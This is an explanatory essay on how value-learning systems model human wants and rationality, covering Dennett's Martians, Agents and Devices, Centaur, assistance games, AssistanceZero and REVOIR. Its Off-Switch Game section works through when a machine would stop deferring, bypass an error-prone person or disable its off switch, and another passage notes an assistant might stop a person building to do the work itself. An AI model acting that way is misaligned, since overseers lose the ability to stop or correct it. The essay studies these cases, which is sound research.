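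For example, with today's medicine, a person who wants to be healthy and a person who wants their organs kept in a certain state want much the same treatment. If a future doctor offers them mechanical bodies, the first may accept and the second may refuse. A learner that had replaced "healthy" with a description of organs would predict both people well until that offer, but could then wrongly predict that the first would refuse.

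A commenter thought Steiner was too confident, arguing that a machine that understands the level below our values can express our values in those terms. The commenter added that travellers learn what foreigners care about even though no two brains encode the world in the same way. Steiner replied that people who agree on every ordinary case still disagree about trolley problems and visions of utopia, and that a traveller succeeds by talking to people and picking up their concepts. The commenter then proposed that the machine list every reasonable way of extending what it has learned, invent cases where these give different answers, and ask people about those cases. That would probably settle the question of the mechanical body, but it would work less well for questions about the distant future, where Steiner doubts that people's answers are worth much.

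Wentworth agrees with more of this than a reader would guess from the 70%. In an exchange about the language model GPT-3, Wentworth wrote that lower levels of description should generally predict better, and that present networks use concepts like "koala" only because they lack the computing power to do without them. For example, a network trained to label photographs of koalas would predict the labels best by modeling the whole physical process that produces them, which isn't the same thing as a koala. Wentworth had no idea how much computing power a network would need to drop the concept and model the process instead. The other party to the exchange saw no reason to build a system that throws away its higher-level concepts when it gains lower-level ones. Wentworth answered that designers would then need some criterion besides prediction for deciding what the system keeps, and that finding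 one is the point of the theoretical work.

So the same theory predicts that an agent-level model will emerge and then disappear as the learner gains computing power. A learner can lose the concept of wanting long before it can simulate molecules, since any laptop could run the mechanistic model of the cake-eater. The fact that real machines are far from simulating molecules is therefore only limited reassurance.

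### Dennett's Martians

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised an extreme case as an objection to Dennett's intentional stance. Suppose Martians were such good physicists that they could predict every human movement from particles alone. They could watch Wall Street as a cloud of particles and predict its closing figures days ahead. To them, we would be as simple as thermostats are to an engineer. If they never needed to treat us as having beliefs and desires, perhaps we have them only from the point of view of observers as limited as we are.

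Dennett answered that the Martians would be missing something real. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they predict the exact motions of the broker's fingers on the phone and the vibrations of the vocal cords. But the broker could have placed that order with countless other movements or in a different voice, and the effect on the market would have been the same. Martians who don't see this have missed a pattern that exists whether or not they look for it.

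He then imagines a contest between a Martian and an Earthling. Both listen as Mr. Gardner phones his wife to say he is bringing the boss home within the hour, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will arrive and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but has to compute everything that happens on the drive, including the braking that prevents a collision at a junction five miles away. The Earthling's success without these calculations looks like magic to the Martian.

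The contest illustrates Wentworth's argument well. The Earthling only needs to hear one side of a phone call to make its prediction, so a learner with limited resources would have good reason to copy its method. But a learner with unlimited resources would have little need for that method, since the Martian predicts just as accurately without it. The Martian could rerun its simulation with different finger movements and discover that the trades come out the same, but it doesn't need to do this to predict what will happen.

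*Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett written for AI safety researchers, interprets the Martian example as showing that having intentions is partly relative to the observer. More importantly here, it notes that Dennett considers it beyond doubt that behaviour contains a pattern of beliefs and desires, but leaves open whether a matching pattern inside the brain produces it. A learner that modelled people down to the level of neurons would find something resembling a desire only if a matching pattern in the brain does produce the behaviour.

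The computer scientist John McCarthy wrote in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979) that concepts such as belief are meaningful only within approximate theories. He thought people destroy these concepts without justification when they demand a definition that works in every possible state of the world. If he was right, a more exact theory of the cake-eater is not necessarily a better theory of what the cake-eater wants.

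Dennett noticed a flaw in his story. The Martian makes a bet with the Earthling, so it already treats one human as having beliefs and a wish to win. He concluded that Martians might fail to apply the intentional stance to us, but must have the concepts of belief and desire, since any beings who observe, predict and communicate must see themselves as having both.

### Concepts that depend on the thinker

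A machine's concepts of belief and desire might therefore fit itself but not us. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent AI theorist who expects advanced AI to be catastrophic, raised a similar worry in a comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. The essay offers a guess at Yudkowsky's view, which is that AI systems will think in concepts alien to ours where it matters, and gives that view a 10–20% chance of being basically right.

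In his comment, Yudkowsky expects some kinds of AI concepts to diverge from ours more than others. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, because electrons belong to the shared environment. He expects more divergence in concepts about action, and the most in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the thinker's own internals. His example is "easy to understand". A machine with no such thing as effort might have no matching concept, and might instead sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them.

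He considers human values heavily reflective. A later comment in the discussion gives two examples: people care about their own emotional states, such as pain and delight, and they want some control over their own futures. If a robot's only goal were to minimise the amount of blue in the universe, that goal would have almost nothing reflective in it. The cake-eater's "craving" is plainly reflective, as human values are.

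Some participants weren't persuaded. One pointed out that a reflective concept can be restated as facts about the person who uses it. A human who met an intelligent alien species could learn what it finds easy to understand and what it values without consulting their own feelings, and a machine could do the same with us. Another compared the machine to an actor who plays a murderer convincingly without feeling the urge to kill.

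I think these replies show that a machine could *predict* what people call a craving. But a weaker form of Yudkowsky's point still holds. The machine might hold the concept as a long list of facts about a foreign species, and that list could be accurate for familiar desserts but unreliable for pleasures nobody has had yet. Yudkowsky thought the larger disagreement was about whether machine learning can reliably aim a system at a concept, even when the system has that concept. Wentworth replied that he doesn't expect ordinary training to do that either.

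### When the mechanistic description wins

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between the two kinds of description into a calculation. They consider a system that receives inputs and produces outputs. A device description maps what has happened so far directly to the next output. An agent description names a goal and assumes that the system usually picks the best action for reaching it, with some rate of error. Each kind of description is a weighted average over many candidates, and the two kinds start with equal odds. Bayes's rule then gives

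P(agent | behaviour) = M(agent) / [M(agent) + M(device)],

where each M is the probability that one kind of description gave to the outputs that actually occurred.

The negative natural logarithm of these probabilities is easier to work with. It gives a loss in nats, and lower is better. If a model gave cake a probability of 0.73, its loss is 0.31 nats if the person takes cake and 1.31 nats if the person takes fruit. A lead of one nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

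Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Their devices react only to the last move and to whatever is in the cell ahead, while their agents have the goal of reaching one of the balloons.

| What the triangle did | Cost as a device (nats) | Cost as an agent (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
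| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would have done | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The clumsy route to the balloon still counts as the work of an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach and a reactive rule would have had trouble getting there. The triangle that switched balloons is the most instructive case. Describing it as an agent takes 30.3 nats if the description allows its goal to change, but 92.1 if the goal is fixed, which is far worse than describing it as a device. An imposed human model could likewise do worse than a mechanistic one because its designers had described an agent badly.

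The grid experiments are short, so they don't show what happens as evidence accumulates. To work that out, we need to count the bits it takes to state a model as well as the bits it takes to correct its errors. *Agents and Devices* suggests giving each description a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so that a more complicated model starts with less weight.

Take an invented case. A mechanistic model of the cake-eater, with its entries for sleep, blood sugar and plates, costs 200 nats more to state than the cake formula. In return, it predicts each choice 0.05 nats better on average. After n choices its lead is

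0.05 × n − 200.

After 1,000 choices the mechanistic model is still 150 nats behind the agent-level model, and a learner that uses Bayes's rule would give it almost no weight. It catches up at 4,000 choices. The odds reverse abruptly, from about 150 to 1 in favour of the agent-level model at 3,900 choices to about 150 to 1 against it at 4,100. At one dessert an evening, 4,000 choices take eleven years, but if the same mechanistic model works for everybody, a learner that watches 4,000 households sees that many in one evening.

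The handicap is fixed and the gain grows with the data, so any steady advantage in prediction eventually outweighs it. Orseau and colleagues note more generally that the bias from the starting weights quickly vanishes with evidence. They also show that when computing time isn't penalized, the agent description can have only a limited head start. This is because a device can contain an interpreter, a program that takes a goal and works out what an agent with that goal would do, which adds at most the interpreter's length to the device's description. Penalizing computing time as well greatly weakens this result, which fits Wentworth's view that scarcity protects the higher-level concept.

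The calculation assumes that behaviour comes either from an agent or from a device, with no other option, and this may not hold for real learners. A learner could keep Δ and gain the 0.05 nats by adding a correction for sleep. Mechanistic re-description then happens only if, after all the corrections, a term for what the person wants no longer improves the predictions enough to justify keeping it. The empty fridge suggests that the term would often still be worth keeping. However, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies, so good predictions wouldn't show whether the term stood for a want or for something else.

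### A network trained on ten million choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind so far. The researchers trained a network, Centaur, to predict what people do in psychology experiments. Their dataset, Psych-101, describes 160 experiments in plain text, including slot machines, gambles, memory tests and planning games, with 60,092 participants and about 10.7 million choices. They started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and added a small set of parameters, equal to 0.15% of the original number, which they trained to predict only the participants' responses.

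On the tenth of participants held back for testing, Centaur's average loss was 0.44 nats per response, compared with 0.58 for unmodified Llama and 0.56 for the specialised models that psychologists had built for each task. This means Centaur typically gave the response a person actually made a probability of about 64%, against 57% for the specialised models. It predicted responses better than those models in every experiment but one.

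Many of the specialised models are agent-level, including reinforcement learning models, in which a person learns which options are rewarding, and prospect theory, which describes how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities. So this is a real case of a learned predictor outperforming agent-level models, by more than twice the margin in the invented example.

Centaur also beat the specialised model when the tasks changed. When the spaceships in a planning task became magic carpets, it scored 0.51 against the specialised model's 0.61, where lower is better. With three slot machines instead of two, the scores were 0.42 and 0.98. But *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* also includes a case study in which a simple rule matched Centaur. People chose between two products using four expert ratings, and a language model produced a readable rule for their choices: count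 the positive ratings, and let the best expert break ties. The researchers looked at the choices that Centaur predicted and the rule missed, then replaced the strict order with a weighted average of the two heuristics. On a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, where lower is again better, the first rule got 181.7, Centaur 72.5 and the revised rule 71.7. In that experiment, at least, Centaur's advantage came from something a person could write down, which the older models had left out.

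Other researchers doubt that Centaur models people in any interesting sense. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu found that much of its advantage comes from regularities in the order of people's choices. Centaur beat the specialised models even when Xie and Zhu gave it no task. When they removed the record of earlier choices, it did worse than those models on other tasks.

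Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on three altered versions of the four tasks it predicts best. They deleted the instructions, replaced them with an order to press J every time, or removed everything except the sequence of keys pressed. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two of the four when it had only the keys. It did significantly better with the full text in every case, so it also uses the context.

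The misleading order seems to me the weakest of the three tests. The text still shows a participant who clearly isn't pressing J every time, and a good predictor of people should conclude that this participant is ignoring the order. The test with only the sequence of keys is harder to explain away. A model that forecasts from earlier key presses alone is purely mechanistic, a more elaborate version of "cake, 73%".

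Centaur also appears to lack human limits. Science (2025) reported critics' findings that it recalls far more digits and responds faster than people can. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that even a perfect match with human behaviour would explain little, because a model can predict behaviour without explaining it. Musslick (2025) agrees that Centaur isn't yet a reliable stand-in for participants, but notes that a good simulator needn't reproduce the underlying process. For example, AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold.

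AlphaFold is an uncomfortable comparison for value learning. Nobody loses anything if it skips the process of folding, because a protein has no wishes. But a predictor that skips human cognition could miss what people want, and *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that outputs alone can't separate a system that works as people do from one that doesn't. That limit also applies to a verdict against Centaur, so its outputs can't establish that it has no representation of wants. Settling the question would mean looking inside the network. Psych-101 is also an odd place to search for wants, since many of its experiments tell participants what to want, such as to score as many points as possible.

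### Language models expect people to be rational

Ordinary language models give nearly the opposite result. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked five models of the GPT-4 generation to predict which of two gambles a person would choose in 9,831 problems, each answered by at least 15 people. They compared the predictions with the real choices and with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher expected value (the sum of each payoff times its probability).

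When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions correlated 0.94 with the expected-value rule. People's actual choices correlated only 0.48 with it. The figure for the smallest model, Llama 3 8B, was 0.57, and it rose with capability. GPT-4o's predictions correlated 0.61 with what people really chose. (When the researchers asked it to predict monkeys instead, its answers became less rational and closer to the human data.)

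A second test reversed the task by showing the models which set of objects a person had picked and asking them to infer the person's preferences. GPT-4o's inferences correlated 0.97 with those of human judges who saw the same 47 choices. The language models' inferences matched those of people, who assume that others choose rationally even though actual human choices depart from rationality.

This is fairly good evidence that a predictor trained mostly on text can behave as though it had an agent-level model of people, without designers specifying a formula like Boltzmann's. It is weaker evidence for natural abstractions, because a text-trained model may have absorbed how people write about one another, which would tell us little about what concepts a learner would form from raw observation. Developers also trained these models on human ratings of their answers, so they aren't pure cases of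 emergence. The model of people that emerged is also close to the strict one that has trouble explaining why people buy lottery tickets.

The emergent human model also varied with the prompt. Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4-Turbo's predictions correlated only 0.41 with expected value, and the best account of them was a mixture in which it sometimes ignored the probabilities. A designer who hopes to use an emergent human model would have to specify which prompt elicits it.

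The contrast with Centaur suggests that the training data matters a great deal. Llama was trained on text about people, and Centaur is Llama trained further on what people did. But a network can also help predict people without being trained on data about them. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) describes a language model trained on synthetic arithmetic problems. Its internal representations helped predict human choices between gambles, and did so best when the probabilities and values in the problems occurred as often as they do in real life. This model is very unlikely to have had a concept of a person, but it may have learned part of what a chooser does, since weighing a gamble is largely arithmetic.

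Work from 2026 mostly studies the choices language models make themselves, not how they represent human choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) finds that reasoning models maximise expected gains when they have no explicit instructions. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) report that as models grow larger or more advanced, their answers become more human-like on tasks about preferences, while on tasks about beliefs the advanced large models are often rational. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) finds that models' choices are consistent with utility maximisation but lack the instability seen in how strongly people respond to prices. It also warns that agreement in choices doesn't show agreement in mechanism. A perfectly rational machine could still understand that people aren't perfectly rational, so these findings don't settle what the models expect of people.

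*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reviews Centaur's successors and describes GeCCo, a system in which a language model writes candidate theories of a task as short, readable programs. These programs matched or exceeded both Centaur and the best handmade models. This suggests that, at least for laboratory tasks, predicting people accurately doesn't require an unreadable statistical model. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compares Centaur with later systems trained on surveys and conversations. It ranks each system by how many others it beats at matching human data, which a system can do with any kind of internal description.

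*Cross-Centaur* (2026) has a more promising design. Its network reads what a person did in one task and a description of a second task, then predicts what the same person will do in the second. Knowing that someone tends to repeat the last key press helps little, because the new task has different keys and options. A person's wants should carry over, since someone who dislikes risk when choosing between gambles may well dislike it elsewhere. But general carelessness and slow reaction times may carry over too, and a predictor could do well by tracking those instead of wants.

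## How do assistance games build in an assumption about human rationality?

In an assistance game, the designers specify that the human has a goal the machine isn't told, rather than relying on a predictor to discover that people have goals. The machine has to be useful while it learns what the goal is.

Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, studied an early form of the problem. A person picks a goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, and an assistant sees every step the person takes but not the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a second player, and later papers use almost the same definition. The game consists of:

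- states s, each describing the world at one moment;
- one set of actions for the person and another for the machine;
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
- reward parameters θ, which describe what the person wants and which only the person can see;
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, both players' actions and θ, and which both players receive;
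- a probability distribution over starting states and values of θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

In the cake-eater's kitchen, the state is what is on each shelf, θ can be the single number Δ, and the machine can fetch a dessert or wait.

A policy π(a | s, θ) describes the person's behaviour by giving the probability of each action in each state for each possible want. The machine can't see θ, so its own policy depends on the whole history of states and actions. Once the designers have fixed the human policy, the machine's best response is whatever policy gives the highest expected total reward,

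J = E[ Σ γᵗ · R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) ],

where the sum runs over the time steps t.

### The part that designers cannot leave out

Nothing in this definition requires the person to be rational. Fern and colleagues state that the person's policy need not be optimal in any sense. But θ must be one of its inputs. When the machine sees the person do a in state s, it updates its belief b about θ by Bayes's rule:

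new b(θ) ∝ b(θ) × π(a | s, θ).

The earlier calculation with five cakes and two fruits used this rule, with the Boltzmann formula as π. Designers may use a different policy for π, even one learned from data, but it must still give the probability of each action for each thing the person might want. The machine therefore treats what the person does as evidence about what they want.

If a policy gives the same probabilities whatever θ is, observing the human's actions never changes the machine's belief about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested a range of assumptions about human rationality with a simulated robot that learned from demonstrations of how to move around a grid. The robot learned nothing when it modelled the demonstrator as purely random. It also did poorly when it modelled the demonstrator as perfect, because many different rewards lead to the same best path. It did best when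 it assumed a moderate amount of noise.

In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, π is the planner and θ is the reward function, so their theorem still applies to an assistance game. The designers deal with it in advance by choosing the planner. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) leaves more of the planner open. It models an assistant that advises someone whose bias and reward parameters are both hidden. For the cake-eater, the hidden parameters would be Δ and the habit b, and the designers' starting beliefs could determine how much of the behavior is attributed to each.

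Assistance games usually assume rationality because it makes the problem manageable. Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best assistance is very hard in general (PSPACE-complete), even when the world has no randomness. Their proof relies on a person whose actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. To avoid such cases, they studied a restricted version in which the person is competent alone and accepts useful help, and help never does harm. When their assistant has to learn a new person's policy, it starts by giving more weight to policies closer to optimal, so it learns quickly if the person is nearly rational.

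### Acting alone or acting to be understood

A rational person will sometimes act differently when they know a machine is watching than when they are alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a person who values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ, where θ is 0.49. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

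If the person were alone, the best choice would be to make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that expects people to act as if alone will conclude from two staples only that θ is below 0.5, so it will make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to this person. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person gives up 0.02 at the start and gains about 4 later.

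Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people choose the actions that would be best if they were acting alone, so it wrongly predicts the behaviour of people who are trying to teach. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found a more extreme case in a simulated kitchen. Although waiting achieves nothing by itself, it was sometimes the person's best move, because picking up an ingredient was more likely to mislead the robot about the recipe.

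*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses a toy-block example to show that the solo assumption can even leave a person with no way to correct a robot. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person and the robot will each add one more. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one on top and one at the side. Suppose the person wants the wide shape, but the robot initially thinks there is only a 20% chance of that.

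The person puts a block at the side. Someone building the tall shape alone would do the same half the time, so the robot's belief in the wide shape rises only to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3.

The robot puts its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person had started on top, the robot would have taken that as proof of the tall shape and put its own block at the side. Either way, they build the wrong structure. This happens whenever the starting belief is below one third, and assuming the person is more rational doesn't help.

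As a remedy, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that assumes the person chooses each move with the robot's reaction in mind. A block at the side then signals the wide shape and a block on top signals the tall one, so the robot can become certain after one move. Their proof applies in the limit where the person is perfectly rational, and it covers games in which every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. The new assumption also requires more of people than the solo assumption does, because somebody who wants the tall shape but casually starts at the side would now get the wide one.

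### When a machine should accept being switched off

The assumed level of rationality also determines whether a machine has a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a machine three options. It can carry out an action without asking the person. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer, which means proposing the action and letting the person allow it or press the off switch.

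Suppose the machine believes that an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7.

A faultless person would allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring to them is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the person makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, they stop some good actions and allow some bad ones. Deferring is then worth

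0.9 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 0.2 × (−20) = 6.8.

| How the machine models the person | Value of deferring | Value of acting at once | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never makes a mistake | 9 | 7 | Defer |
| Makes a mistake 10% of the time | 7.9 | 7 | Defer |
| Makes a mistake 20% of the time | 6.8 | 7 | Act |
| Presses the switch 20% of the time regardless of the action | 5.6 | 7 | Act |

The action and its likely effects are the same in every row. The machine stops deferring once the assumed error rate passes about 18%.

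In the last row, the machine models the person as a chance event, like lightning striking the power supply. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a machine with this model never gains by deferring, because the switch carries no information about whether the action is good. If a machine comes to predict switch presses from causes unrelated to what the person wants, it loses its reason to defer. Mechanistic re-description is therefore a safety problem as well as a problem for learning values.

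A Boltzmann model treats the person as more reliable than a fixed error rate does, because it makes serious mistakes rarer. With β = 0.2, the person allows the good action 88% of the time and the bad one only 2% of the time, so deferring has an expected value of 7.9. With β = 0.1, the person allows them 73% and 12% of the time, and the expected value of deferring falls to 6.3. Designers often pick β by hand, and halving it is enough to change the machine's decision.

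The machine's uncertainty matters as much as the person's reliability. If it learns more and the probability of harm falls from 10% to 1%, acting at once is worth 9.7 and deferring to a faultless person is worth 9.9. It should now bypass anyone who errs more than about 2% of the time. A machine that is completely certain should defer only to someone who never makes a mistake. For a machine whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², *The Off-Switch Game* gives the gain from deferring as

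σ² × (how strongly permission depends on value) − |μ| × (chance that the person overrules the machine).

Sometimes the machine should overrule the person. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. Designers also can't guarantee deference by making machines as unsure as possible about what people want, because such machines would be of little use. In the game, the switch is the machine's only source of information about what the person wants. A machine with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know, and then decide.

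In this paper, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and his co-authors answer the objection that people aren't rational. They agree that perfect rationality is often an untenable assumption. Their formula requires only that a person be less likely, on average, to press the switch the better the action is for them, and that the machine be uncertain enough for that signal to be useful.

I think this is a good answer to the objection that assistance games need perfectly rational people. But it doesn't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair, in which people reliably allow what is bad for them and stop what is good. The assumption that people are more likely to allow an action the better it is for them is still normative, even if few people would object to it.

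### Building houses in Minecraft

For years researchers could solve assistance games only in very small settings, with fewer than twenty possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, solved one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. The game takes place in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubes. A person and an assistant share a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each empty or holding one of nine kinds of block. Only the person can see θ, the blueprint of a house. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns one point, and each mistake loses one.

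Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Early in training, most of the assistant's attempts to place or break blocks were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly. They warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could do the work itself.

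Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by searching through possible sequences of moves. A search of this kind has to know what will happen after each move and what reward it will bring. In an assistance game both depend on the hidden blueprint. AssistanceZero therefore uses a neural network that reads the history so far and produces four outputs:

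- how promising each of the assistant's possible actions looks;
- how much reward to expect from this point on;
- the probability of each kind of block at each location in the finished house;
- the probability of each action that the person might take next.

The search uses the network's third output to estimate rewards and its last to simulate the person's moves. Training uses a simulated person, and the simulator has the real blueprint, so training can correct the network's predictions about the house directly. The improved network then guides the search in the next round.

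The first experiments paired each assistant with a simulated person that had learned to imitate human players, on houses the assistant had never seen:

| Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

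With AssistanceZero, the simulated person finished more of the house while taking about a fifth fewer actions. Turning off the search after training did not change the results, so the network had learned to do as well without it.

### Which assumed human trained the best assistant

Laidlaw and colleagues then compared eight models of the person. Two were planners that try to maximise the reward, one of them close to the Boltzmann model. Three learned only by imitation, from 18 recorded sessions in which five people built houses alone or with a human helper. The other three combined imitation with planning, using an imitation model to suggest likely human actions and a search to favour those that bring more reward.

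| Human model | Loss when predicting people who build alone (lower is better) | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, close to Boltzmann | 12.23 | 99% |
| Planner, AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation, all sessions | 1.89 | 41% |
| Planning and imitation, all sessions | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The planners built much faster than people do but predicted human actions very badly. The imitation models predicted individual actions best but built too slowly, probably because small errors accumulated. The combined model predicted nearly as well and built at close to human speed.

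Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant with each of eight human models and tested every assistant with all eight. The combined models produced the best assistants overall. The two planners, which assume that people are rational or rational with noise, produced the worst, although that assumption makes the mathematics easiest.

They adjusted the balance between planning and imitation by comparing the model with real players. More planning made the model build faster than people, while more imitation made it slower. So the degree of rationality in the best human model was partly measured. This paper, which Russell also co-authored, gives a more practical answer to the objection about irrational people, because designers don't have to guess how people fall short of their goals if they can watch them do it.

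But they could measure this only because they had given the players their goals in a blueprint, and so knew which actions were mistakes. Nobody can provide a similar record of what the cake-eater wants, so we can't identify the cake-eater's mistakes in the same way.

The agent-level model, the policy π(a | s, θ), belongs to the simulated person used in training. The assistant's own network predicts the person's next action directly from the history, without using θ as an input, and separately predicts the blueprint. It represents what the person wants because the designers trained it to output the blueprint.

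Laidlaw and colleagues also tested an assistant that predicts the person's next action and takes it when confident, much as a code-completion tool does. The combined human model needed 245 actions to build a house alone and 240 with this assistant. It needed 241 with a version trained further on recordings of a human helper, and 179 with the assistant trained with AssistanceZero. These results show that predicting a person well and helping them can be quite different skills. They don't prove that predictors are poor helpers in general, because the AssistanceZero assistant was also trained to plan.

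Sixteen people then built houses under four conditions: alone, with the imitation-trained helper, with the AssistanceZero assistant, and with an expert human. After a practice round, each person built the same house under every condition, and the order of the conditions varied. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, the imitation-trained helper averaged 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and a player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. The study was small, but it tested the assistant with real people after training it only with a simulated one.

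### Conversations as assistance games

Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch how developers could train chatbots this way. The actions would be messages, and θ would be a written description of a task. One language model would play the person, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant would start out unsure of the task, so it would have a reason to ask questions. It would also gain less from fooling the person, because the judge sees the real task.

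REVOIR, a method from *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), works similarly but needs no training. The paper defines a conversational assistance game in which θ is a sentence describing what the user wants. REVOIR has a language model propose several possible intents and score how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates how a user with each intent would answer a question, and estimates how much better it could act after hearing the answer. It asks the question only if the expected improvement outweighs the trouble of asking.

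Suppose someone asks for dessert, and the assistant thinks they want cake with probability 0.6 and fruit with probability 0.4. The right dessert is worth 10 points, the wrong one is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 1 point. Bringing cake at once has an expected value of 6 and asking first has a value of 9, so the assistant should ask. If the person can exchange the wrong dessert for the right one with a loss of 2 points, bringing cake at once has an expected value of 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 9.2, so the assistant should bring cake without asking.

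Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. With examples of other users to learn from, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences while asking about a fifth as many questions as a model trained specifically to ask them, which satisfied 44%. In a separate test with ambiguous questions, ordinary reasoning models asked for less clarification as they reasoned more. They seemed to use the extra reasoning to improve their answer to whichever question they had assumed.

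*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) found a similar tendency not to ask. It gave language models a person's plan for stacking blocks but only some of the person's goals. None of the models asked about the other goals, and on average they identified well under half of them.

The assumed human in REVOIR is a language model prompted to behave like a user with a particular intent. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues add a few rules, such as requiring users to answer the questions they are asked. They deliberately tested the assistant with a different user model from the one it was given, which makes the test more realistic, but both were simulations. They leave tests with real users to future work.

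Simulated users can be too helpful. In one experiment in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), the simulated user answered any vague question by revealing the next part of its hidden goal, so the assistant learned to keep asking whether the user had anything else to add. The researchers then trained it with a stricter simulated user that didn't reward this.

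In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of simulated user matters to real people. Their set-up has the structure of an assistance game, though they don't call it one. The simulated user knows a hidden intent, and the assistant sees only the conversation. They trained otherwise identical assistants with different simulated users. One simulated user was a language model told to play a user, and another was the same model further trained on what real people had written to chatbots.

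In a study with 283 participants, the assistant trained with the role-player won 51% of comparisons with the original, untrained assistant, no better than chance. The assistant trained with the more realistic simulator won 58%. Using a larger model as the role-player didn't improve the results, but using a larger model trained on human messages did. Suh and colleagues attribute the failure to role-players being too predictable, whereas real people skip steps, rephrase things confusingly and get frustrated. The study's results agree with the Minecraft result, in a setting much closer to how people use AI.

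Suh and colleagues had no blueprints like those in Minecraft, so they asked a language model to read each real conversation and summarise what the user was trying to achieve, then used that summary as the hidden intent. The designers built in the assumption that the user wants something, but the language model's emergent model of humans determined what that was. If that model of humans tends to assume that people are more rational than they are, as Liu, Geng and colleagues found for the GPT-4 generation, the training data will contain the same assumption. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trains simulated users to evaluate each of the assistant's replies from the user's point of view, so the learned model supplies judgements of success as well as behaviour.

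*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) instead trains a coding assistant to increase the influence of the programmer's own choices. The assistant can write the parts that the programmer would predictably have written and leave the less predictable decisions to them. It needs to predict what people will type, but it doesn't need to infer their goal or be given a description of it. The paper tests this method only on competitive programming problems, where people almost always welcome help reaching their next real decision faster. The method may help the cake-eater less, because their most predictable action is to take whatever is at the front of the fridge.

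## How badly does a wrong human model mislead the learner?

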